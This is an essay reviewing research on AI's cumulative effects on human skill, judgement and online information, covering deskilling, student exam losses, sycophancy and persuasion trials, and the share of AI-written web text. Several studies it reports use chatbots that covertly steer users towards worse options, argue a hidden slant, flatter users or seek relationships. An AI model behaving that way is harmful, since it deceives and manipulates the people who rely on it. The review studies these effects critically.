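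*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues included 795 colonoscopies before the change and 648 after it. With these samples, a 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. It would probably be wider if it accounted for the same few doctors doing all the procedures. The system was an image classifier, so the result applies to chatbots only by analogy.

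The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the system, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other researchers' published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the scope, and a slower withdrawal gives more time to look. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced lesions, did not fall significantly. If the doctors had lost skill, both should have fallen too, although advanced lesions are rarer, so a drop in their detection would be harder to confirm.

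Even a real drop in detection might not be a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor who looks less carefully on a day without the system still knows what an adenoma looks like. Her lapse would be closer to giving up sooner, and she might recover within days once she knew about it. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Lenharo that the finding needs confirmation. We also can't tell from averages for two three-month periods whether detection was still falling at the end, as we would expect if the harm were cumulative.

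A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and colleagues gives a clearer example of forgetting. It examined accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that didn't use AI. When they lost the system, they could no longer do several routine tasks. The study shows that disuse can destroy a professional skill, but not how many years that took or how quickly the accountants could have relearned the work.

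### What happens over months and years

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) put the phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt" in the subtitle of *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble quoting from their own essays. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Those who had switched from ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

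In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that Kosmyna and colleagues would have needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They add that the team ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses without clearly explaining how it corrected for the number of tests, and reported one of the results on quoting in opposite directions in different places. The fourth session reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity could have affected the results. Search-engine users quoted their essays as well as people with no tool, which counts against the idea that handing over more work always builds up more cognitive debt.

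To show the accumulation claimed in the subtitle, researchers would have to find that unaided performance gets worse as sessions with ChatGPT add up. The ChatGPT group wrote unaided only once, at the end, so even a larger sample could not have shown a trend.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) has far better data on this question. It covers 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county, where the share using generative AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. Students chose whether and when to start. The paper compares the change in each user's marks with the change over the same months among students who never used AI. The two groups had nearly identical marks before the users started.

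After six months, students who used AI scored 18% higher on homework and finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. But they scored 20% lower on monthly closed-book exams. The loss was 5% among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and 30% among those who reported five hours or more. It was larger for students who started with high marks than for those who started with low ones.

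These losses are large enough to raise doubts. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes describes the drop in monthly exam marks, 1.4 standard deviations, as extraordinary for education research. Averaging marks over seven to nine subjects narrows their spread and so inflates the figure, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 standard deviations. Demombynes also suggests that some event, such as a parent leaving to work in another region, might lead a child both to use AI and to do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a fall of more than 20% in six months was extremely rare without AI, happening to only five non-users. Outside events are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

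Another puzzle is that users saved only 5–6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study, and that students who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork too. They also rely on students' recollection of when they started. Their evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The two kinds of exam gave different results on whether the harm accumulates. The loss in monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off. Some of that growth may have come from students relying more on the tools, since homework times kept falling as they learned to use them. Strömberg and colleagues think gaps in knowledge also built up, because the exam loss grew faster than the time saved. But if each gap made all later learning harder without limit, the loss should have kept growing.

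The loss in entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size, 24% for entry to senior high school and 18% for university. These exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI six months beforehand had learned most of it without AI, while one who started two years beforehand had not. This is accumulation in the strict sense, because earlier gaps remained as new ones formed. The loss is also limited, since a student can't miss more than the whole syllabus. But AI use in the county was still low in 2023, so the two-year estimates depend on a small group of early adopters.

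Strömberg and colleagues also found some adaptation. Among students who had used AI for five months, the loss in monthly exams fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. It fell by about as much among students who had started in October 2022, even though their exposure was longest. Perhaps students learned to use AI better, or their teachers adjusted. A runaway loop would have increased the loss, and the decline fits poorly with the description of generative AI as "cognitive cancer" in *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about the study.

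American data show a decline across a population, though they don't follow individuals. Rismanchian and colleagues, most of whom work for the publisher McGraw Hill, used records from its mathematics platform ALEKS. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. When students were supervised and could not easily use AI, the difference disappeared.

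Students' knowledge seems to have suffered too. On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. If 60% of students would otherwise have solved a problem, a fall of that size means that about 53% solve it. Rismanchian and colleagues inferred AI use from the type of problem rather than observing it directly. Each quarter also brought new students, and more of them used AI, so results could decline steadily from one quarter to the next even if each student who used AI suffered only a one-time loss of skill.

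### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result from the Chinese study. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other chatbot. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead on another unaided test (0.21 standard deviations), and they wrote better essays without AI.

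About half of the gain, in percentage points, remained a week later. The comparison is rough because the second test was a separate one, but it directly measures what carried over, which was a benefit. The gains lasted among students who used AI mainly to explain things. The 9% of AI users who had it do the writing submitted better essays in the first session but had no such advantage when they wrote unaided a week later.

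The two studies probably disagree mainly because of how long students spent studying. In the American experiment, students could finish before the 35 minutes were up, but those with AI spent as long learning, on average, as those without it. In China, AI users spent much less time on their homework than other students. Among students there who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment, AI users and non-users had similar exam scores. This suggests that the harm came from students studying less or leaving the thinking to AI, and not from AI making an hour of study less useful.

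People have drawn opposite conclusions from that comparison. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued that students who use AI do as well as others or better once one controls for study time. *The 50 Percent Problem* replies that controlling for study time removes the effect at issue, since AI does its damage by reducing study time. The reply is right about what happens when schools leave teenagers to use AI as they like. Richards's comparison is more relevant to whether the harm is avoidable, but it relies on the few AI users who kept up their hours. After five months of using AI, 81% were finishing homework in less than the 50 minutes it normally took even the quickest non-users. The comparison also isn't an experiment, and the students who kept up their hours may have had stricter parents.

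AI tools designed for teaching have done well in several trials. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. The gains from AI and human tutors were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Strömberg and colleagues note that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class. The World Bank reports that a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations.

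Some workers also kept what they learned from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. Contractor and Reyes also cite research on customer-support agents that is consistent with the agents having learned from the AI.

A journal in the Nature group retracted a meta-analysis that found ChatGPT improved student learning, 404 Media reported in *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The paper had put the average gain at 0.867 standard deviations. Critics found that it gave inconsistent counts of the studies it included and weighted those studies wrongly, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

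Summaries that report harm need checking too. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) concludes that people who used ChatGPT or Google did well at first but struggled to retain what they learned. On two of the three tasks, however, the ChatGPT group forgot more because it had learned more at first, and its average on the retention test was still higher than the control group's (65.5 to 59.3 and 64.5 to 45.9).

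### Whether the loop closes, and whether people recover

There is less evidence for the last step of the loop, in which weaker skill leads people to hand over more work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who chose to ask AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The help may have slowed their learning, or weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for it. The second explanation would support the last step of the loop but not the earlier ones. AI users' scores with help overstated what they could do alone, so someone who judges her ability by her assisted work may not realise that she needs practice.

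*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. The share who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, which the paper interprets as part of a process of deskilling. But its evidence is people's confidence and reported use, and they may have used AI more because it had improved or because their colleagues were using it. To test whether losing skill leads people to delegate more, researchers would have to track unaided skill and see whether a fall in it predicts more delegation later, among people with the same tools and workload.

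Recovery has had even less attention. Liu and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin all tested people too soon to observe it. Strömberg and colleagues classify students as users from their first month of use onwards, so their main comparison can't show what happens to those who stop. The fourth session of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* comes closest to a washout, but one unaided essay is too little practice to show whether people recover. A better test would take AI away for several weeks and measure unaided performance at the start, in the middle and at the end. If the gap closed within days, daily users would have little reason to worry about carry-over, although students who never learned the material might still need to be taught it again.

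Records of how people use AI show which tasks they hand over, but not what the same people could do alone, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Fan concludes that we cannot determine from existing measurements whether AI erodes skill formation across a population.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

The strongest objection to this research is that losing a skill may not matter. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, but most drivers would still rather have it. Brookings gives the example of grocery shopping, which has left most of us unable to forage for food but has freed much of our time. On this view, testing people without AI is like testing accountants without calculators. A lower score is a harm only if people will need to work without AI, or if the skill is valuable for some other reason.

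The objection is strong for some skills. Anthropic, for example, expects that remembering the exact syntax of a programming language will matter less as AI writes more code. The objection is weaker for children, because some skills are needed to learn others. A pupil can use a calculator for fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that she won't be able to learn algebra without understanding them. Brookings similarly argues that adults who offload a task have usually learned to do it first, while a child may offload it before learning how.

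Generative AI also differs from a calculator in that people need to check its work. A chatbot can write code that looks right but fails, and finding the fault takes much of the skill that writing the code would have taken. The largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was on debugging questions, so the engineers who used AI were furthest behind on the skill they would most need to supervise it. This could cause further harm if many people came to rely on AI work that they couldn't check.

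This reply has limits, because checking is sometimes much easier than doing. Most people can confirm that a crossword answer fits the clue even if they couldn't have thought of it, and software can test some code. As AI becomes more reliable at a task, people also have fewer errors to catch. The claim that people need to keep a skill in order to check AI's work therefore has to be shown for each task, and the need may shrink over time.

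Colonoscopy patients could be better off even if their doctors' unaided skill had declined, provided the AI system was always available and doctors found more adenomas with it than they ever had alone. In the Polish clinics, however, it was available only on some days, so any decline in skill would harm patients who came on days without it. The benefit on days with AI is also in doubt, because *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that an earlier randomised trial of the same kind of system found no improvement in detection.

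## Judgement after repeated conversations with AI

People who use AI have to decide when to believe it. A programmer may know enough to find the fault in a chatbot's code but never look for it, and somebody who asks for advice about a quarrel has no way to test the answer. Repeated use could affect people's judgement in three ways. They might get used to accepting answers without checking them. They might hear their own opinions confirmed so often that they stop doubting them. Or they might learn a bias from a system's answers and apply it to decisions they make without AI.

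Most experiments on these possibilities measure the effect of a single session. In a few trials, people talked to a chatbot repeatedly for days or weeks, and these provide better evidence on whether the effects accumulate.

### Accepting answers without checking them

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot about each problem. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with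 a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% versus 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the damage. People without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong, and someone who would have answered 10 cents anyway loses nothing by hearing it from a chatbot. Compared with the 46% accuracy of people without the chatbot, accuracy was 25 points higher (71%) on problems where the chatbot was right and 14 points lower (32%) on problems where it was wrong. At these rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time before people did worse with it than without it. In the experiment, it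 was wrong about half the time, and people did about 5 points better with it.

Accepting answers unchecked could still do harm where errors have serious consequences, and it could become a habit if people never find out which answers were wrong. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win more, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. According to premise 4 of the argument for slow harm, this kind of correction is missing. But people rarely get feedback so quickly in everyday life, and even these participants followed most of the wrong answers.

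Feedback is especially scarce when people ask for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues on 233 people facing decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Participants rated four options, consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and these made the odds that participants would prefer a worse option roughly 5 to 8 times as high. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, and people who think bad advice has helped them have no reason to stop asking for it.

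People may also resist an AI's arguments less than another person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people debated questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

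However, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. Shaw and Nave tested each person in a single session, so their results don't show whether people check chatbots' answers less after a year of using them.

### Having one's own view confirmed

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user without good reason. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or to repair it. The replies also made people trust the AI more and depend on it more. Greater dependence could expose people to more sycophantic replies later, which would compound the harm.

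Evidence is mixed on whether being agreed with hardens people's opinions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, cite an experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Attempts to weaken those views made people less confident for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. Perhaps this is because people already know the arguments for their own side, in which case a chatbot that agrees with its users may entrench their politics less than one might fear.

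Li and colleagues give the example of a user whose assistant keeps endorsing her side of a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested something close to this, by having 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, and they were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, because someone can be unwilling to apologise without thinking worse of the other person. But it suggests that a single flattering conversation distorts judgement less than Li and colleagues' example might lead readers to expect, though a long series may have a different effect.

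### Learning a bias from an AI system

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot studied how a bias could pass from people to an AI and back. Their experiments involved 1,401 people, and the main experiment had three steps.

1. People looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They had a slight bias towards sadness, and called about 53% of the groups sad.
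2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers. It called about 65% of the groups sad. When the faces give a classifier little to go on, it scores best by choosing the more common label, so a small bias in the training data can become a larger one in its output.
3. New participants judged the faces alone and called about half of the groups sad. Next, they saw the classifier's answer after each of their own and could change their minds. They did so in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with them. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's, also shifted, until they were calling about 56% of the groups sad.

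The third step matters most here because the bias remained when people judged alone. They had started to see the faces more as the classifier labelled them, rather than only deferring to it. Bias grew significantly more in these exchanges than when people interacted with other people, and participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

The same process can improve judgement. In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving in a given direction, and those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. In a third, however, people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, which mostly showed white men. Afterwards, they chose white men more often when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager.

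The face experiment went round the loop only once, so it doesn't show the snowball effect that Glickman and Sharot describe, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. To show one, researchers would have to train a second classifier on the new participants' answers, show its output to another group, and continue until the bias stopped growing. People also usually get some correction from outside the loop, for example when a friend they thought was sad says that she isn't.

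### How much of one conversation lasts

Experiments on political persuasion give one of the few direct measurements of carry-over. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had language models try to persuade people about British political issues, then contacted some participants again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

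If the effect faded at a constant rate, about 97% of it would have survived each day. In the simple model of accumulation, someone who had such a conversation every day would eventually move 30 to 35 times as far as they did after the first. But the immediate effect was about 10 points on a 100-point scale, so they would have to move at least 300 points, which is impossible. Later conversations must therefore have much less effect than the first, or the effect must fade differently when people have many of them. For someone who had one such conversation a month, the model predicts a total effect of at most about 1.7 times the first, which is more believable.

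It is also unclear whether such a shift is harmful, since a lasting change of mind can be for the better. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially on average, and people trusted the AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy than after it had argued against it. But later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Lead stored in bone can't be removed so easily, so this result counts against the comparison with poison,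 at least for false beliefs that somebody notices and corrects.

### Trials that repeat the dose

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest of these trials, which gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

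Timing may explain part of the difference, if the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation soon afterwards. But even if the effect then faded as fast as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, 8 or 9 points would remain after a month. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments which assign people to openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have such conversations.

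The result is strong evidence against one version of the slow-poison argument, in which a chatbot with a hidden slant gradually changes the opinions of everybody who uses it for ordinary purposes. It is weaker evidence about carry-over, because people may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If only one user in ten ever raised the topic, an average shift of 0.034 standard deviations would be consistent with a shift of 0.34 among those users, about as much as the open conversation produced. People would encounter a slant much more often if it concerned a subject they ask about every day, such as health or relationships.

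Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of repeated sycophancy by assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do harm.

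By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral chatbot. This difference appeared early and then held steady. If 99% of a slowly accumulating effect carried over from each day to the next, the effect would have reached only about a fifth of its eventual size after three weeks and would still have been rising almost in a straight line. The steady difference suggests that people decided quickly how useful the chatbot was and kept to that opinion, rather than growing more reliant on it over time.

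Users did feel better understood by the chatbot as the sessions went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. This could affect judgement indirectly, since friends and family are often the ones who tell us we are wrong.

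The direct measures of judgement barely changed. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people less intellectually humble or more certain of their views, or lead them to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. With about 340 people in each group, the trial can't rule out a change in humility of up to about 0.15 standard deviations, but it does rule out a large one under conditions the researchers designed to bring out the harm.

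In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to create five versions that differed in how "relationship-seeking" they were, meaning how much they joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the rest to discuss political ones.

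On a 100-point scale, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Moderately friendly versions produced more attachment than the friendliest ones, so extrapolating from the moderate versions would have overestimated the effect of the friendliest.

Kirk and colleagues found a different pattern for reliance, which they measured by asking people whether they wanted to discuss their problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they acted on its advice or used its information. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This is among the better evidence for accumulation in any of these trials. But the gap could have widened because reliance fell in the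 politics group, and four weeks is too short to show whether the gap was about to level off.

Users also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. The friendlier versions produced about one more such case for every 23 people than the colder ones did. That effect is modest in a trial but could involve many people if it held across the population.

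A month of conversations with the friendlier versions also made people about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious. In a separate group who had a single conversation, the shift was under 1 point and could have been due to chance. Kirk and colleagues infer that people's beliefs about AI in general change only after repeated interactions. However, the single-conversation group completed its final survey a month after talking to the AI, while the other group had only just finished its conversations, so one conversation might have had an effect that faded. The researchers also did not randomise people between the two groups.

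In the most recent trial, by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships once a day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had their answers to a long questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, thought it more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. These increases may be partly an artefact, because the trial had no group without a chatbot and the analysis excluded people who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot less. Greater willingness to follow the advice was also a benefit if the advice was good.

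Personalisation made little difference, although Li and colleagues had suggested that memory could strengthen the feedback loop between a user and a chatbot. People felt no closer to a chatbot that remembered them, and in a final test they accepted no more of its impossible suggestions, but the rate at which they revealed personal information grew faster. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory mostly had no effect, although people noticed it. Memory doesn't seem to be what makes people rely on a chatbot, at least over weeks.

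In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so its results can't separate these explanations.

| Trial | Length and dose | Outcome | Course over time |
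|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation, retest after a month | Political opinion | Faded to 36–42% |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | 8 weeks, covert argument when the topic arose | Opinion on an economic policy | Only 1 point by the end |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Turning to AI rather than friends or family | Appeared early, then held |
| | | Feeling understood by the AI | Grew |
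| | | Intellectual humility | No effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, every weekday | Appeal of friendlier AI | Faded |
| | | Extra reliance from emotional topics | Grew |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days, daily | Willingness to follow advice | Grew in all groups |
| | | Extra closeness from personalisation | No effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks, amount of use varied | Effects of assigned conditions | None significant |

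The effects that grew were mostly on how people relate to the AI, such as how much they rely on it and whether they feel understood. Effects on opinions and humility changed little or faded. On these results, repeated conversation does not seem to damage judgement cumulatively, as lead exposure damages IQ. Growing reliance could still damage judgement later if people took more and more decisions to an adviser that was often wrong.

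### From trials to ordinary use

These trials could understate the harm from ordinary use. None lasted longer than eight weeks, so they would have missed any effect that takes longer to appear. The participants were mostly adults from the general population, so the results may not apply to children or to people in a mental health crisis. The researchers also chose which chatbot people used. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose one to continue with, 55% picked the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to. People who can choose may therefore expose themselves to more flattery than a trial would.

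Companies may also increase people's exposure to relationship-seeking behaviour. They often train models on which replies people prefer in brief interactions, and Kirk and colleagues point out that friendly behaviour is most appealing then. The researchers tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. This is a slower version of the loop that Glickman and Sharot studied, with people's short-term preferences in place of their judgements about faces.

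But trials can also overstate the effect of ordinary use, because they get people to have conversations they might never have started. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that in experiments AI now changes minds better than champion debaters do, but argues that there is still no evidence of this outside them. AI may also change what people say more easily than what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people. Some acted as advisers, and the rest decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those deciding liked the AI's advice better than another person's, but neither kind changed how much they gave. Tadepalli, however, describes a study in which AIs that were trying to persuade people got them to donate more. AI may therefore change what people do when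 it is trying to persuade them, but not when it only gives advice.

Records of real conversations could help settle how much reliance grows outside trials. An Anthropic analysis of tens of thousands of conversations, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that sycophancy was most common when people asked about relationships, and that users sometimes push the AI into validating them. But a count of sycophantic replies doesn't show whether a particular person asks for more reassurance over time. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and separate growing dependence from other reasons for using a chatbot more, such as a divorce or a better model.

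## AI-generated material in the public supply of information

AI now generates some of what people find when they look things up, read the local news or listen to music, even if they have never used a chatbot. This ambient exposure is harder to reduce than chatbot use, because people often can't tell which pages AI wrote.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes several ways that generating text cheaply could make information worse. A long article used to take time to write, so readers could treat its length and polish as weak evidence that the writer had done some research. They lose that evidence when an article takes almost no time or money to produce. Search engines may then rank the article highly, AI tools may garble it in a summary, and developers may train new models on it. The harm depends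 on how much of the material gets through each stage, and people publish far more of it than anybody reads.

### How much text AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful measurement so far of AI text on the web. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

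Researchers find such text with detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of language models. A detector can mistake human writing for AI writing, or miss AI writing. To measure the first kind of error, Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector on pages archived between 2019 and 2021, when almost no web text came from AI. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. To measure the second, they ran it on text they knew to be AI-generated. It caught 72% of the English text in one collection but only 36% of the text in other languages. Their estimate of 24% corrects for both kinds of error.

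The share of web pages with AI text is still uncertain. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and detector and found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% a month later. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for misses, but if the detector caught 72% of AI text, correcting for both kinds of error would raise their figure to only about 13%. Their detector setting seems to have been stricter, and so likely to miss more AI text, since Pew Research Center reports that it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages, which contain less AI text. The share of English-language pages with AI text could therefore be anywhere from a tenth to a third, depending partly on how much AI editing is enough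 to count, but both teams found that it was rising quickly.

These figures include old pages that nobody could have written with AI. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10–15% of all pages carry a date. According to Visokay and colleagues, the marketing firm Graphite found that the AI share of new English articles rose sharply, then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share of the whole web can keep rising after the share of new articles levels off, because new pages still contain more AI text than older ones.

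Researchers often estimate the overall share of AI text in scientific papers without judging any single paper. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it now appears in 2% of all sentences, about a quarter of them must come from AI. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang et al., 2025) uses many words at once and estimates that language models had modified about 22% of sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. *The AI review lottery* (Russo et al., 2025) uses a detector on reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and subtracts the expected false alarms. It concludes that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews. The share was lower in newspapers. Visokay and colleagues report that about 9% of 186,000 American articles published in summer 2025 showed signs of AI, and most of those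 came from small local outlets.

These percentages don't measure how much of the information is bad. A scientist who asks a chatbot to correct her English raises them in the same way as a website that invents news.

### How much of it reaches people

In music, the supply of AI-generated material far exceeds people's exposure to it. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), and 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically generated by bots to collect royalties. If the same proportion still holds, real listeners' plays of AI-generated tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45%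 of all streams, so someone who plays 1,000 tracks would hear, on average, between one and five that AI made.

AI tracks are new and compete with decades of older music, so their share of streams would be low even without filtering. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the company has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations. Deezer credits its own measures for the low share, which is plausible but also good publicity, and a service without a filter might have a higher share. Even a small share of streams can reach many people. Deezer (2026) says that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users think they have none.

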